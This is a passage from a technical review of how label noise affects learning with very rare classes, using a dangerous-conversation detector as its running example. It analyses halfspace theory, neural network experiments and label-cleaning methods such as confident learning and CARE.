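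By the rule above, the 16,120 self-reported patients are equivalent to about 2,100 diagnosed ones. Tsoi and colleagues also report a substantial drop in effective sample size after the correction, but the 23andMe data were still useful. Only two of the 16 genome regions they newly linked to psoriasis reached the required significance without them.

### Learning a boundary in many dimensions

A classifier usually has to learn many weights at once, and the pattern of the errors then matters even more than their number. The standard model for studying this is the *Gaussian halfspace*. Each example is a list of d numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. An example's score is a weighted sum of its numbers, scaled to have the same average and standard deviation, and the example is positive if its score exceeds a threshold t. The boundary between the classes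 is therefore flat, with the positives on one side. For a base rate of 0.01%, t is about 3.7, so the boundary lies far from the centre of the data. The learner has to find the boundary's position and, most importantly, its direction, which is the direction of the shortest path from the centre to the positives.

Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, analyse a simple method. It averages only the examples with the rarer label and takes the direction from the centre to that average.

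This method works well when the labels are correct. At a base rate of 0.01%, the positives have an average score of 3.96, and in every direction unrelated to the score they average zero, apart from random error. That error adds up over d dimensions, so the method needs roughly d positives, or d/π examples in total, to find the direction to within an angle of about 1/t, which is 15 degrees here. An older method, which adds up the positives and subtracts the negatives, needs about d/π² examples even without label errors, because the negatives add much random error and almost no information about the direction.

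Flat noise fills the rare-label group with ordinary examples from the middle of the data. These average about zero in every direction, so they shorten the group's average without turning it away from the true direction. With the running example's error rates, its length falls from 3.96 to 0.33, in proportion to label precision, and random error can easily exceed what is left. If the flat error rate stays fixed while the class gets rarer, label precision falls in proportion to π, and the number of examples needed grows like d/π² instead of d/π. With 1,000 dimensions and a base rate of 0.01%, that means 100 billion examples instead of 10 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the error rate is at most about the base rate, the number needed still grows like d/π.

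### Errors near the boundary

Mazumdar and colleagues then consider noise that depends on an example's distance from the boundary. Labels close to the boundary may be nearly random, but errors become rarer further away, and no example has more than a 50% chance of a wrong label.

Label noise concentrated near the class boundary can produce even more false positives than noise spread evenly across examples, but most of them are examples just short of the boundary. The boundary is far from the centre of the data, so these examples lie in almost the same direction as the true positives. Including them therefore leaves the average vector long and pointing in roughly the right direction.

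Suppose that annotators see each score with a random error of standard deviation 1 and label an example positive if this noisy score exceeds t. They miss 41% of the positives and label 0.42% of the negatives as positive. Both rates are about four times those in the running example. The last column gives the number of examples needed for an angle of about 1/t with 1,000 dimensions.

| Labels | Contamination | Length of the average | Examples needed |
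|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 3.96 | 9 million |
| Flat noise, f = 0.1%, m = 10% | 92% | 0.33 | 120 million |
| Flat noise, f = 0.42%, m = 41% | 98.6% | 0.05 | 1.1 billion |
| Boundary noise, f = 0.42%, m = 41% | 98.6% | 2.08 | 0.7 million |

The last two rows have the same error rates and the same contamination, but flat noise needs about 1,500 times as many examples. Boundary noise beats correct labels in this case because the annotators label 43 times as many examples positive, and nearly all of them help locate the boundary. This advantage applies to finding the boundary's rough direction with this method. A boundary that is 15 degrees off would catch only about 60% of the positives, and the learner still has to find the threshold.

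An equation from the paper explains the pattern. Let g(u) be the chance of a wrong label at distance u from the boundary, and let φ(t) be the height of the bell curve at the boundary. Then

labelled share × length of the average = (1 − 2g(0)) φ(t) + average of −g′(u).

The first term comes from the sudden change in the labels at the boundary. It is tiny for a rare class because few examples are there. The second term measures how quickly errors become rarer with distance. Under flat noise, g never changes, so the second term is zero. If labels at the boundary are coin flips, the first term is zero and the entire signal comes from the second. The guarantee holds even if g falls very slowly, but not if g stays level over long distances.

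Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that 30% of inputs of a certain kind are positive, and that annotators label each one positive with 30% probability. The labels then have the same distribution as the true classes, so they are just as useful for training. Several independent sets of such labels can be more useful than one set of true labels, because together they indicate how likely an input of that kind is to be positive.

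Real annotators' errors probably lie somewhere between the two patterns. Dobi and colleagues report that expert review at Pinterest typically finds false positives to be close to the policy line, and rarely plainly harmless. But for a class as rare as 0.01%, a small flat component of the errors can still dominate, as the 0.1% in the running example does.

### A limit for efficient algorithms

A cleverer method might seem able to recover the direction from labels with flat noise. In principle the information is there. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, note that about d/ε examples are enough to get within ε of the lowest possible error rate, whatever the base rate. (For a rare class, ε has to be smaller than π to be of any use.)

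Algorithms that run in a reasonable amount of time may need far more examples than are needed in principle. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when a third of the labels are wrong at random, any efficient *statistical-query algorithm* needs at least about √d/π² examples. These algorithms use the data only through averages, as gradient descent does. With d = 1,000 dimensions and a base rate π of 0.01%, the bound is about 3 billion examples, compared with about 10 million in principle. A similar bound holds for methods based on low-degree polynomials. Neither bound rules out a fast algorithm of another type, but together they cover much of what people use in practice.

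Their own algorithm needs about d/ε + d/π² examples when π is larger than ε. The d/π² term comes entirely from the first step, which finds a rough direction. After that, the algorithm uses only examples in a thin band next to its current boundary. A small turn of the boundary changes the correct label for many of these examples, so each is far more informative than an example from the middle of the data.

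### Learning in two stages

Mazumdar and colleagues propose a remedy using two sets of labels. The first set comes from careful annotators, who err mostly on borderline cases, and averaging the examples they label as rare gives the rough direction. The second set can have flat noise, provided the noise rate is known, and the learner uses it to find the threshold and refine the direction. The method needs about d/π examples in the first stage and d/ε + 1/ε² in the second. The lower bound doesn't apply because it concerns learners that see only labels with flat noise.

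The 1/ε² term comes from fitting the threshold and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d. For a class this rare, it can be the largest term. When ε is 0.01%, it equals 100 million, which is larger than d/ε when d is below 10,000.

Keeping the cleaner and noisier labels separate can also matter. If half the labels in a mixed pool are perfect and the other half have 10% flat noise, the pool has 5% flat noise overall, and a learner that can't tell the two halves apart gets little benefit from the perfect labels. Labels with boundary noise would help more than perfect ones in such a pool, because their error rate varies with distance from the class boundary. When several annotators label each example, a team can look for those who answer without reading and remove their labels.

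These results rely heavily on the bell-curve model. Mazumdar and colleagues expect the method to work for other data that look the same from every direction, but warn that on less symmetrical data the rare-label average can point away from the true direction. The features of real conversations are unlikely to be symmetrical in this way, so the numbers above are a better guide to how the required number of examples grows than to how many a real dataset needs.

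### When boundary errors cause permanent bias

Content-dependent noise can also mislead a classifier permanently, as it did when two thirds of the harmless chemistry questions were mislabeled. Boundary noise does no harm in the halfspace model because wrong labels don't outnumber correct ones at any point.

Borderline errors don't always meet that condition. Suppose annotators are slightly too strict and always draw the line at a score of 3.5 instead of 3.72. All their errors are close to the boundary, and only 0.013% of negatives have the wrong label. The rare-label average still points in the right direction. But every example between the two lines is mislabeled, so the learner sets the threshold at 3.5 however much data it has, and 57% of the examples it flags are harmless.

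The averaging method also works only if the errors depend solely on distance from the boundary. Suppose the false alarms in the running example are somewhat more common in conversations with technical vocabulary, which is unrelated to danger. If the falsely flagged conversations average one standard deviation above normal in their use of technical vocabulary, the rare-label average points about 70 degrees away from the true direction, however large the dataset. This can happen even if no conversation has more than a 15% chance of a wrong label. A flexible classifier would still learn the correct decisions if it had enough data, including enough dangerous examples to distinguish danger from technical vocabulary.

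## Experiments on neural networks with wrong labels and unequal classes

The results on sample size in the previous section come from models simple enough to analyse mathematically. Neural networks are harder to analyse, so most of what people believe about how well they tolerate wrong labels comes from experiments, nearly all on images.

### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Much of the optimism about training with wrong labels dates from 2017, when Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on a fixed set of correctly labelled images plus up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one. With 100 random labels per correct one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10 from guessing. A small convolutional network trained on these labels recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set. With ten random labels per correct one, a larger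 network reached 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Label counts explain how this is possible. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. With 100 random labels for every correct one, images of a 3 receive about 66,000 labels reading "3" and about 60,000 for each other digit. Each count varies by only about 250 through chance, so the correct label is clearly the most common. If there were only ten images of a 3, the counts would be about 110 and 100, each varying by about 10, and more often than not at least one of the nine wrong labels would outnumber the correct one.

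The networks therefore needed much more data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels with 10 random labels for each, and 10,000 with 50 for each. The full training set grew by a factor of 23, from 22,000 labels to 510,000. The rule from the previous section, that a signal k times weaker requires k² times as many examples, predicts a factor of 21.

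The paper did not test rare classes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes of about equal size, so random labels spread evenly over the classes hardly change their proportions. If one digit had made up 0.01% of the images, 100 random labels per correct one would have raised its labelled share to about 9.9%, or 990 times its true share. A network might still have recognised the digit, given enough images of it, but a count of the labels would have been useless for estimating how common it was.

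The errors also never depended on the image itself. Rolnick and colleagues did make some wrong labels more common than others, and accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. In another test, they added randomly labelled images from outside CIFAR-10. Photographs from a related dataset did about half as much damage as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, and images of pure static did almost none. The static result offers limited reassurance about detectors, because the test set contained no static, whereas a detector's false alarms come from ordinary harmless traffic that it must classify every day.

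Rolnick and colleagues' explanation for the robustness also assumes that every class is common. Networks learn from small batches of examples (128 at a time in most of these experiments), and the effects of random labels within a batch roughly cancel. In the running example, only about one batch of 128 in seven would contain a conversation labelled "dangerous", and about one in 87 would contain a conversation correctly given that label. Errors can then cancel only over many batches. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches and lower learning rates helped with noise, and these adjustments may matter even more for rare classes.

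### More noise or fewer positives

In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021), Gu, Masotto and colleagues varied the class balance directly in two tasks with two classes each, PatchCamelyon (whether a patch of tissue contains cancer) and Cats vs Dogs. To imitate human annotators, they trained 10 to 20 networks of varying quality on about half of the data and had a randomly chosen network label each remaining image. They then removed images to make one class rarer while keeping the total number of images constant, and compared networks trained on the correct labels with networks trained on the noisy ones.

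The gap between the two grew as the classes became more unequal, on both tasks and at several noise levels. Gu and colleagues plot the gaps as curves without giving values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

In a dataset of fixed size, a rarer class has fewer examples, which can do harm even when every label is correct. According to *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), networks fit the common class first and the rare one later, and what they learn about the rare class often fails to carry over to new examples. The harm grows with the imbalance and the complexity of the data, and disappears when the classes are well separated.

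This can't be the whole explanation for the result of Gu and colleagues, because they compared clean and noisy training at the same class balance. The clean network had just as few positives. At least three other effects could widen the gap, though:

- Contamination rises. If 10% of each class is mislabelled, 10% of the labelled positives are wrong when the classes are equal, and 50% are wrong when positives make up a tenth of the data.
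- The remaining positives are too few to average out their own label errors.
- The score itself becomes more sensitive. Gu and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision over all levels of recall. Suppose noise raises a detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 3% while its recall stays at 90%. With equal classes, precision falls by 2 percentage points, from 99% to 97%. With 10% positives it falls by 14 points, from 91% to 77%, although the detector has changed by exactly the same amount.

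The third effect matters to anyone who has to review the flags, but it is not evidence that the network learned less. To separate the three effects, an experiment would have to keep the number of positives fixed while adding negatives, and also report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

*When Noisy Labels Meet Class Imbalance on Graphs* (2025) reports that accuracy fell in networks of linked documents as the classes became more unequal. Label noise stayed at 30% throughout, so imbalance alone might account for the drop.

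### Calibration in smaller groups

A network can also keep its accuracy while its predicted probabilities become inaccurate. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) studied this problem, called poor *calibration*, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out to be positive. They randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in census, credit and online-comment data and measured calibration separately for the largest and smallest demographic groups.

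Flipping test labels while keeping the model fixed changed the calibration error by a larger percentage in the smallest group on every task. In the income prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the measured error by at least 20%. Flipping just 5% of the training labels instead caused significant changes for the smallest groups. Large networks were less sensitive than smaller models.

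Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a small group has too few correct labels left for the model to learn its patterns. That is plausible for the training errors but can't fully explain the test errors. By the earlier formula, flipping 10% of the labels doesn't change the labelled probability when the true probability is 50%, but raises it by 8 percentage points when the true probability is 10%, whatever the size of the group. Flipped labels therefore harm calibration more in a group where positives are less common, and they cause a larger percentage increase in calibration error in a group that was better calibrated to begin with. Smaller groups also have more random variation.

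These demographic groups differ from rare classes because each contains both positives and negatives, and the model is not trying to detect who belongs to them. In a further test with photographs, training methods designed for noisy labels protected the larger group better than the smaller one, but the smaller group made up 30% of the data. The study is evidence that errors spread evenly over a dataset can harm some groups more than others, but it provides little evidence about a class that makes up 0.01% of the data.

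### Where the errors fall

The theorems predict that content-dependent errors can do more harm than flat noise at the same rate. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving each dataset two sets of wrong labels, one from their simulated annotators and one flipped at random, with the same error rate. These are the accuracies after ordinary training, with classes of roughly equal size:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Errors from simulated annotators | Random errors |
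|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (2 classes) | 10% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| PatchCamelyon | 23% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| Cats vs Dogs (2 classes) | 20% | 85.4% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 25% | 58.8% | 42.3% |

With two classes, as in detection, the simulated annotators' errors did more damage than random errors, though the difference was small at the lowest error rate. With 100 classes, they did much less damage than random errors. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the simulated annotators confusing one mammal with another, which preserves the broader distinction between mammals and vehicles, while random errors blur that distinction too.

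The CIFAR-100 result also shows that a real network can fall far short of the theory for unlimited data, which puts the limit for 100 classes at 99% wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 42% to 30% as the error rate rose from 25% to 43%. The networks had only about 250 images per class and could fit many of the wrong labels individually.

(Simulated annotators are an imperfect substitute for people. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues compared the distribution of their labels with that of real human labels, on a scale where 0 means identical. At the lowest noise level the distance was 0.18, against 0.21 for random errors, so the simulation is closer to human behaviour but not by much.)

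Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, tried to find the most harmful pattern of label errors. They trained a small network on points generated in ten overlapping clusters, with 100 training points per cluster. Random errors hardly mattered until about 90% of the labels were wrong, as the theory predicts. The worst pattern gave wrong labels mainly to points far from any boundary, where the true class is obvious, and always used the most plausible wrong class. This pattern reduced accuracy significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong.

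This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues, who attribute the damage in their two-class tasks to errors close to the boundary. Both results fit the theorems, which show that harm begins where wrong labels outnumber correct ones. Near a boundary, the correct label is only slightly more common than the wrong one, so a few errors in one direction can reverse the majority. Far from the boundary, this takes more errors, but if wrong labels do become the majority, the network learns a new boundary in the middle of a class, and many more decisions change. The harmless chemistry questions in the running example match the second case if they are easy to recognise as harmless and annotators still mislabel two thirds of them.

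The effect was milder on real photographs. Oyen and colleagues mislabelled CIFAR-10 images according to how closely they resembled images of other classes, then trained networks with four methods designed for noisy labels. With 20% of labels wrong and the errors in each class spread over two other classes, accuracy was within about one percentage point of its level when errors depended only on the class. With 40% wrong, it was 2 to 8 points lower. They measured visual resemblance without considering meaning, so their measure may miss the confusions that people make.

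### Inputs that appear only a few times

Large networks can memorise individual training examples, including mislabelled ones. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analyses how this affects inputs that appear only a few times. In Liu's model, an input appears l times in the training data, as l nearly identical examples with independently drawn labels. A network that memorises these examples predicts each label as often as it occurs among them. For example, if one of three similar requests is labelled "dangerous", the network calls such requests dangerous a third of the time.

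When an input appears only a few times, its correct labels may not outnumber the wrong ones. If 30% of labels are wrong, the majority label is wrong 30% of the time for an input that appears once, 16% of the time for one that appears five times, and 2% of the time for one that appears 25 times.

Correcting the training loss can then make the estimates worse. Suppose both classes have an error rate of 30%, and two of three similar dangerous requests are labelled "harmless". The uncorrected probability of danger is 33%. The correction subtracts the expected false alarms and rescales, giving (33% − 30%)/40%, or 8%. Liu proves that the correction has a substantial probability of failing this way when there are few copies of a request, but almost always helps when there are many. Another method, which pushes the network towards confident predictions, has the same weakness.

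With the running example's unequal error rates, the correction instead raises the probability from 33% to 37%, because false alarms are so rare that one "dangerous" label out of three is strong evidence. Liu's proof puts the turning point at one half for all error rates, which is exact only when the two rates are equal. A 50% cutoff still classifies the requests as harmless. If a dangerous request appears only once and has the wrong label, the corrected probability is zero, and no method can recover the correct label from that one alone.

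"Rare" here describes an input, not a class, and common classes also contain rare inputs, which creates a second problem for a detector. Suppose a tenth of the harmless conversations in the running example, about a million, are one of a kind. Under flat noise, about 1,000 of them are wrongly labelled "dangerous", and a network that memorises those 1,000 will flag anything similar. If similar conversations are equally common in the next 10 million, the detector will raise about 1,000 false alarms, even though the label errors are spread evenly. That is roughly as many false alarms as there are dangerous conversations to find.

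Preventing memorisation altogether would also do harm, because a network that ignored one-off examples would fail to learn from the correctly labelled dangerous ones as well as the mislabelled ones. Liu builds on a result by Vitaly Feldman, who showed that when data contain many unusual inputs, a learner has to memorise even those it has seen once to reach the lowest possible error.

Liu's model treats each group of similar inputs as separate. Real networks apply what they learn from one group to others, so they may still catch a request in an unusual form because its content resembles that of better-known requests. The analysis fits best where this transfer doesn't help, as with unfamiliar slang or a new method of attack.

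Even when a model does well on average, its users may not know which individual decisions to trust. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "lottery of mistakes". It defines regret as a mismatch between the mistakes a model appears to make when judged against noisy labels and the mistakes it actually makes. For each training example, the expected regret equals the probability that its label is wrong. In the running example, this is 0.001% for a conversation labelled "harmless" and 92% for one labelled "dangerous". Nearly all the uncertainty about individual cases is therefore in the few conversations labelled "dangerous", which matter most.

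### Human errors and base rates below 1%

Few published experiments seem to combine real human label errors with a class that makes up less than 1% of the data. Studies with a class that rare tend to use artificial errors, and studies of human errors tend to use more common classes.

*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) is an example of the first kind. It makes the largest class about 100 times the size of the smallest in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then randomly replaces 20% or 40% of the training labels. In the usual version of this set-up, each class is smaller than the one before by a constant factor. The smallest CIFAR-10 class then has about 50 images, or 0.4% of the data. If the wrong labels fall evenly on the other classes, replacing 20% of the labels leaves about 40 correct labels there and adds about 270 wrong ones,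 so contamination is 87%. In CIFAR-100, the smallest class has five images, or 0.05% of the data, and the same replacement leaves four correct labels and adds about 22 wrong ones.

Such benchmarks therefore come close to the running example's contamination of 92%, but unlike in detection, the errors are random and the validation images come from a balanced set, held out before the classes were made unequal. On balanced data, the smallest CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the images, so a method that wrongly assigns 1% of the images from other classes to it still has good precision. If the class were as rare as it is in the training data, most of the images the method assigned to it would belong to other classes.

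Medicine is the best source of human labeling errors to study. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 studies published from 2016 to 2023. Measured disagreement between experts, or between one expert's repeated readings, ranged from 5% to 40% depending on the specialty and the dataset. Other errors came from programs that extract diagnoses from written reports, or from annotators without medical training. Most studies that measured the effect found that wrong labels substantially reduced performance. But about a third of the 60 studies added artificial errors to their training data, so there is less evidence on human mistakes than the number of studies suggests.

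*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten training methods on seven datasets. Three of the datasets, two of retinal photographs and one of chest X-rays, contain label errors from clinical practice. Performance fell substantially under these real errors and under high levels of artificial noise. The paper names class imbalance as one of the persisting difficulties, but it ranks the methods by accuracy, which gives little weight to a rare disease.

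*Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case. It comes from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, whose vehicles report thousands of automatic emergency braking (AEB) events a day. The car brakes correctly in over 95% of them, but engineers most want to find the rest, in which it brakes too late or for no reason. Experts examine these cases carefully and label them almost perfectly, but about 1% of the events labelled as correct braking are really late or needless.

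When a class is rare, a 1% error rate in the labels for the common class can hide a large part of the rare one. Suppose experts label 50 of 1,000 events as late or needless and 950 as correct. If 1% of the 950 labels are wrong, experts have missed about 10 of 60 real cases, or about 16%. If they label only 20 events as late or needless, the same error rate hides about a third of the real cases. In the running example, by contrast, false alarms cause most of the distortion.

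Hao and colleagues report that these errors made their model less likely to predict the rare classes. Random errors at this rate should not have that effect on clear cases. If experts miss 16% of the positives at random, "positive" becomes the most common label for a case once its true probability of being positive passes about 60%, instead of 50%. The harm would probably be greater if the missed cases resemble each other, for instance if experts tend to overlook one subtle kind of late braking.

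Their remedy adds synthetic examples of the rare events and removes suspicious labels from the common class. In daily use, the system improved recall of late and needless braking by 80% and halved the manual work. Those figures are for the whole system, including the people who check its output, so they don't show how much of the gain came from dealing with wrong labels rather than from having more examples of a rare class.

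## Cleaning methods that mistake rare examples for errors

Nobody can check 10 million conversations by hand, so most cleaning methods train a network on the noisy labels and treat a mismatch between its prediction and a label as a sign that the label is wrong. This works well for common classes. With a rare class, the network's predictions also differ from many correct labels, because it has hardly learned the class.

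### Small-loss selection

The simplest method has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the recorded labels for a short time.
2. Compute each example's loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the recorded label. A surprising label has a high loss.
3. Keep the examples with the smallest losses, discard the others and continue training.

The method works because networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a wrong label on a familiar kind of input produces a high loss. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes the main variants. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks the small-loss examples that the other learns from. DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the high-loss examples but discards their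 labels.

But networks also learn common classes before rare ones. Early in training on the running example, a network may have learned little more than that 0.109% of the labels are "dangerous", so it assigns that probability to every conversation. The loss is then 6.8 for all 10,899 labelled positives and 0.001 for all the labelled negatives. Suppose the filter drops the 10,000 examples with the highest loss, which is close to the true number of wrong labels. All 10,000 come from the labelled positives, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Of the 899 that remain, about 74 are truly dangerous. The filter has removed about 826 of the 900 correctly labelled dangerous conversations, and contamination is still 92%. The 100 dangerous conversations labelled "harmless" also stay in the data, because their loss is only 0.001.

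Cleaning reduces the number of wrong labels from 10,099 to about 925 and raises overall label accuracy from 99.90% to 99.99%.

A network that had learned to recognise dangerous conversations would do far better. If its predictions matched the labelled probabilities under flat noise, the loss would be 0.1 for a correctly labelled dangerous conversation, 2.3 for a missed one and 6.9 for a false alarm. Dropping the 10,099 examples with the highest losses would then remove every wrong label and no correct ones. Small-loss selection therefore needs a period when the network has learned the rare class but has not yet memorised the wrong labels. That period can be long for a common class, but it may not exist for a class with a handful of examples, because learning the class is almost the same as memorising its members.

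Some methods, such as Unicon, select a share of each labelled class separately. This stops the filter from emptying the rare class, but it doesn't help the filter tell correct labels from wrong ones within that class. If the losses are all similar, selecting 8% of the labelled positives still keeps only about 74 correct ones.

### Noise-robust losses

Another approach keeps every example but limits the influence of surprising labels. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. With the ordinary logarithmic loss, the gradient with respect to that label's score (its logit) has size 1 − p, which is largest when the label is most surprising. A common noise-robust loss is 1 − p, and its gradient has size p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a very surprising label.

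In the running example, the 10,899 labelled positives and the 10 million labelled negatives have equal and opposite total effects on the early network under the logarithmic loss. Under the robust loss, every example has an equally large effect, so the negatives outweigh the positives by 917 to 1 and the network moves towards classifying every conversation as harmless. This would happen even if all the labels were correct. Giving the two classes equal total weight fixes this problem, but each false alarm then also counts about 900 times as much as a correctly labelled harmless conversation.

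In their photograph test, Adebayo and colleagues tried a robust loss, DivideMix and a method that estimates error rates for each input. The smaller group made up 30% of the data. Calibration in the larger group held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration in the smaller group was sensitive to even low rates of label error.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a method designed with class imbalance in mind. The method needs only the recorded labels and a predicted probability for each example from a model that did not train on that example. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used it to pick out suspicious labels in their survey of ten famous datasets.

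The method first sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. It then assigns an example to an estimated true class if the example's predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If an example reaches several thresholds, the method chooses the most probable of those classes. It then tabulates the examples by recorded label and estimated true class, and rescales the table to match the known number of labels in each class. Examples whose recorded label differs from their estimated true class are the suspected errors. The user removes them, reweights each class to its estimated true size and trains a new model.

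Using a separate threshold for each class helps because models often give rare classes low probabilities. If a model never gave the rare class a probability above 40%, a single 50% cutoff would mark every label in that class as wrong.

With missed labels but no false alarms, the threshold for "dangerous" in the running example would be 90%. The false alarms lower it to 7.5%, because most of the labelled positives are ordinary conversations with a predicted probability of 0.1%. The lower threshold does no harm if the noise is flat and the predictions are perfect. Dangerous conversations then have a predicted probability of 90% and harmless ones 0.1%, so any threshold between the two works. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method then finds all the wrong labels and no others, and that it tolerates errors in the predictions as long as no prediction ends up on the wrong side of its threshold.

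Neither proof covers content-dependent errors, and a low threshold leaves little protection against them. Suppose that annotators wrongly label 10% of the 15,000 harmless chemistry questions as dangerous, and that the other 8,499 false alarms are spread evenly. The threshold for "dangerous" is now 8.9%. A model that has learned the labelled probabilities gives each chemistry question 10%, so all 15,000 count as truly dangerous:

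| | Counted as dangerous | Counted as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | 2,400 | 8,499 |
| Labelled harmless | 13,600 | 9,975,501 |

The method estimates that 16,000 conversations are dangerous, when the true number is 1,000. Of the 13,600 supposed misses, 100 are real and 13,500 are correctly labelled chemistry questions. Removing the suspected errors deletes those 13,500 and keeps the 1,500 chemistry questions with wrong labels. Cleaning therefore reduces the share of chemistry questions with correct labels from 90% to zero, and the reweighting makes each remaining one count 6.7 times. Contamination still falls from 92% to 63%, so a team tracking that number would think the cleaning had helped. A simple 50% cutoff would have classified every chemistry question correctly.

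A poor model causes a different failure. If its predictions vary randomly around 0.109%, the threshold for "dangerous" is also about 0.109%, and roughly half of all conversations score above it.

Even on a balanced dataset, the examples a cleaning method flags as errors may differ from those a person would pick. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two on CIFAR-10 and found that they matched poorly.

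### How well detectors find wrong labels

Pickler and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of finding wrong labels. Each method had to flag as many examples as there were wrong labels in the data. The score is the share of wrong labels left after an imaginary expert has corrected everything flagged, so lower is better. These are some of the results on images:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Small loss | Confident learning | Averaged margin |
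|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9% | 24% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 9% | 34% | 52% | 23% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 32% | 42% | 28% |
| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 44% | 66% | 35% |

The third column uses the loss at the end of training, and the fourth uses the default version of confident learning. The last column shows the most reliable method overall, a new combination that averages the network's predictions over all of training and then compares the recorded label with the most likely alternative. Random errors were much easier to find than real ones. Even this method left between an eighth and a third of the real errors in place, depending on the dataset.

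The most important result for rare classes is in an appendix, where Pickler and colleagues observed that most of the detectors did no better than chance in one of the 14 classes of Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs. That class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, which came from real labelling errors. Its contamination of 89% is close to the running example's 92%.

The benchmark also includes credit-card fraud data, reduced to two legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one. In the full dataset, about one transaction in 580 is fraudulent.

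A method can score well and still fail on a rare class. In the running example, a method that flagged 10,099 labelled positives at random would leave only 8% of the wrong labels, better than most results in the table, even though it could not tell a dangerous conversation from a harmless one. An expert reviewing the flags would confirm the 834 correct labels among them, so the method would do no damage, but a program that deleted everything flagged would remove those 834 dangerous conversations from the dataset.

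### Methods built for noise and imbalance together

A separate line of research deals with *long-tailed* data, which have a few large classes and many small ones. Researchers usually measure the imbalance as the ratio of the largest class's size to the smallest's.

In *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described two problems that earlier methods ignored. Mislabeled examples from large classes can fill a small class until it no longer looks small, and within such a class the correctly and wrongly labeled examples have almost the same loss. They proved that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a popular alternative to the loss, has the same weakness because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to the recorded class.

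Their method, TABASCO, therefore uses two other measures within each labelled class. The first also depends on how strongly the network predicts some other class. The second is how close an example lies to the centre of its class in the network's internal representation. TABASCO splits the class into two clusters using whichever measure separates them better, and keeps the cluster that appears to have more correct labels. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 10 and 40% of labels wrong at random, TABASCO reached 56.5% accuracy, against 54.7% for DivideMix and 34.5% for ordinary training.

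More recent methods use a model that was not trained on the noisy labels. *CARE* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can score how well a photograph matches a class name. CARE combines the recorded label, CLIP's prediction from the class names, and the prediction of a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the noisy data. Each version of CLIP contributes a shortlist of likely classes, and the shortlist is shorter for rare classes, so a rare-class label needs stronger agreement. Support for each class accumulates during training, and the class with the most support becomes the corrected label. CARE then recounts the examples in each class and adjusts the training loss for the corrected class sizes.

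Before presenting the results of their method, Li and colleagues show what happens when a correction ignores class size. They fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 10, using different versions of the labels:

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy, rarest classes | Accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| Noisy labels | 50% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Earlier correction, first setting | 24% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
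| Earlier correction, second setting | 25% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| CARE | 28% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

The earlier correction halved the number of wrong labels but lowered accuracy on the rarest classes at both settings. CARE left more wrong labels than either but gave the best accuracy. This is good evidence that the overall share of wrong labels doesn't reliably show whether cleaning has worked.

CARE's gains are modest, however. With a ratio of 100 and half the labels wrong, its accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 75.3% for the same network with a simple adjustment for class size. With a ratio of 10 and 60% of labels wrong, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 79.2%. On food photographs with errors from the web and a ratio of 100, the gain was 0.4 points. In another test, accuracy rose by 5 points on the rarest classes and fell by 1.6 points on the largest. CARE reduced the share of wrong labels in the rarest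 classes from 73% to 53%.

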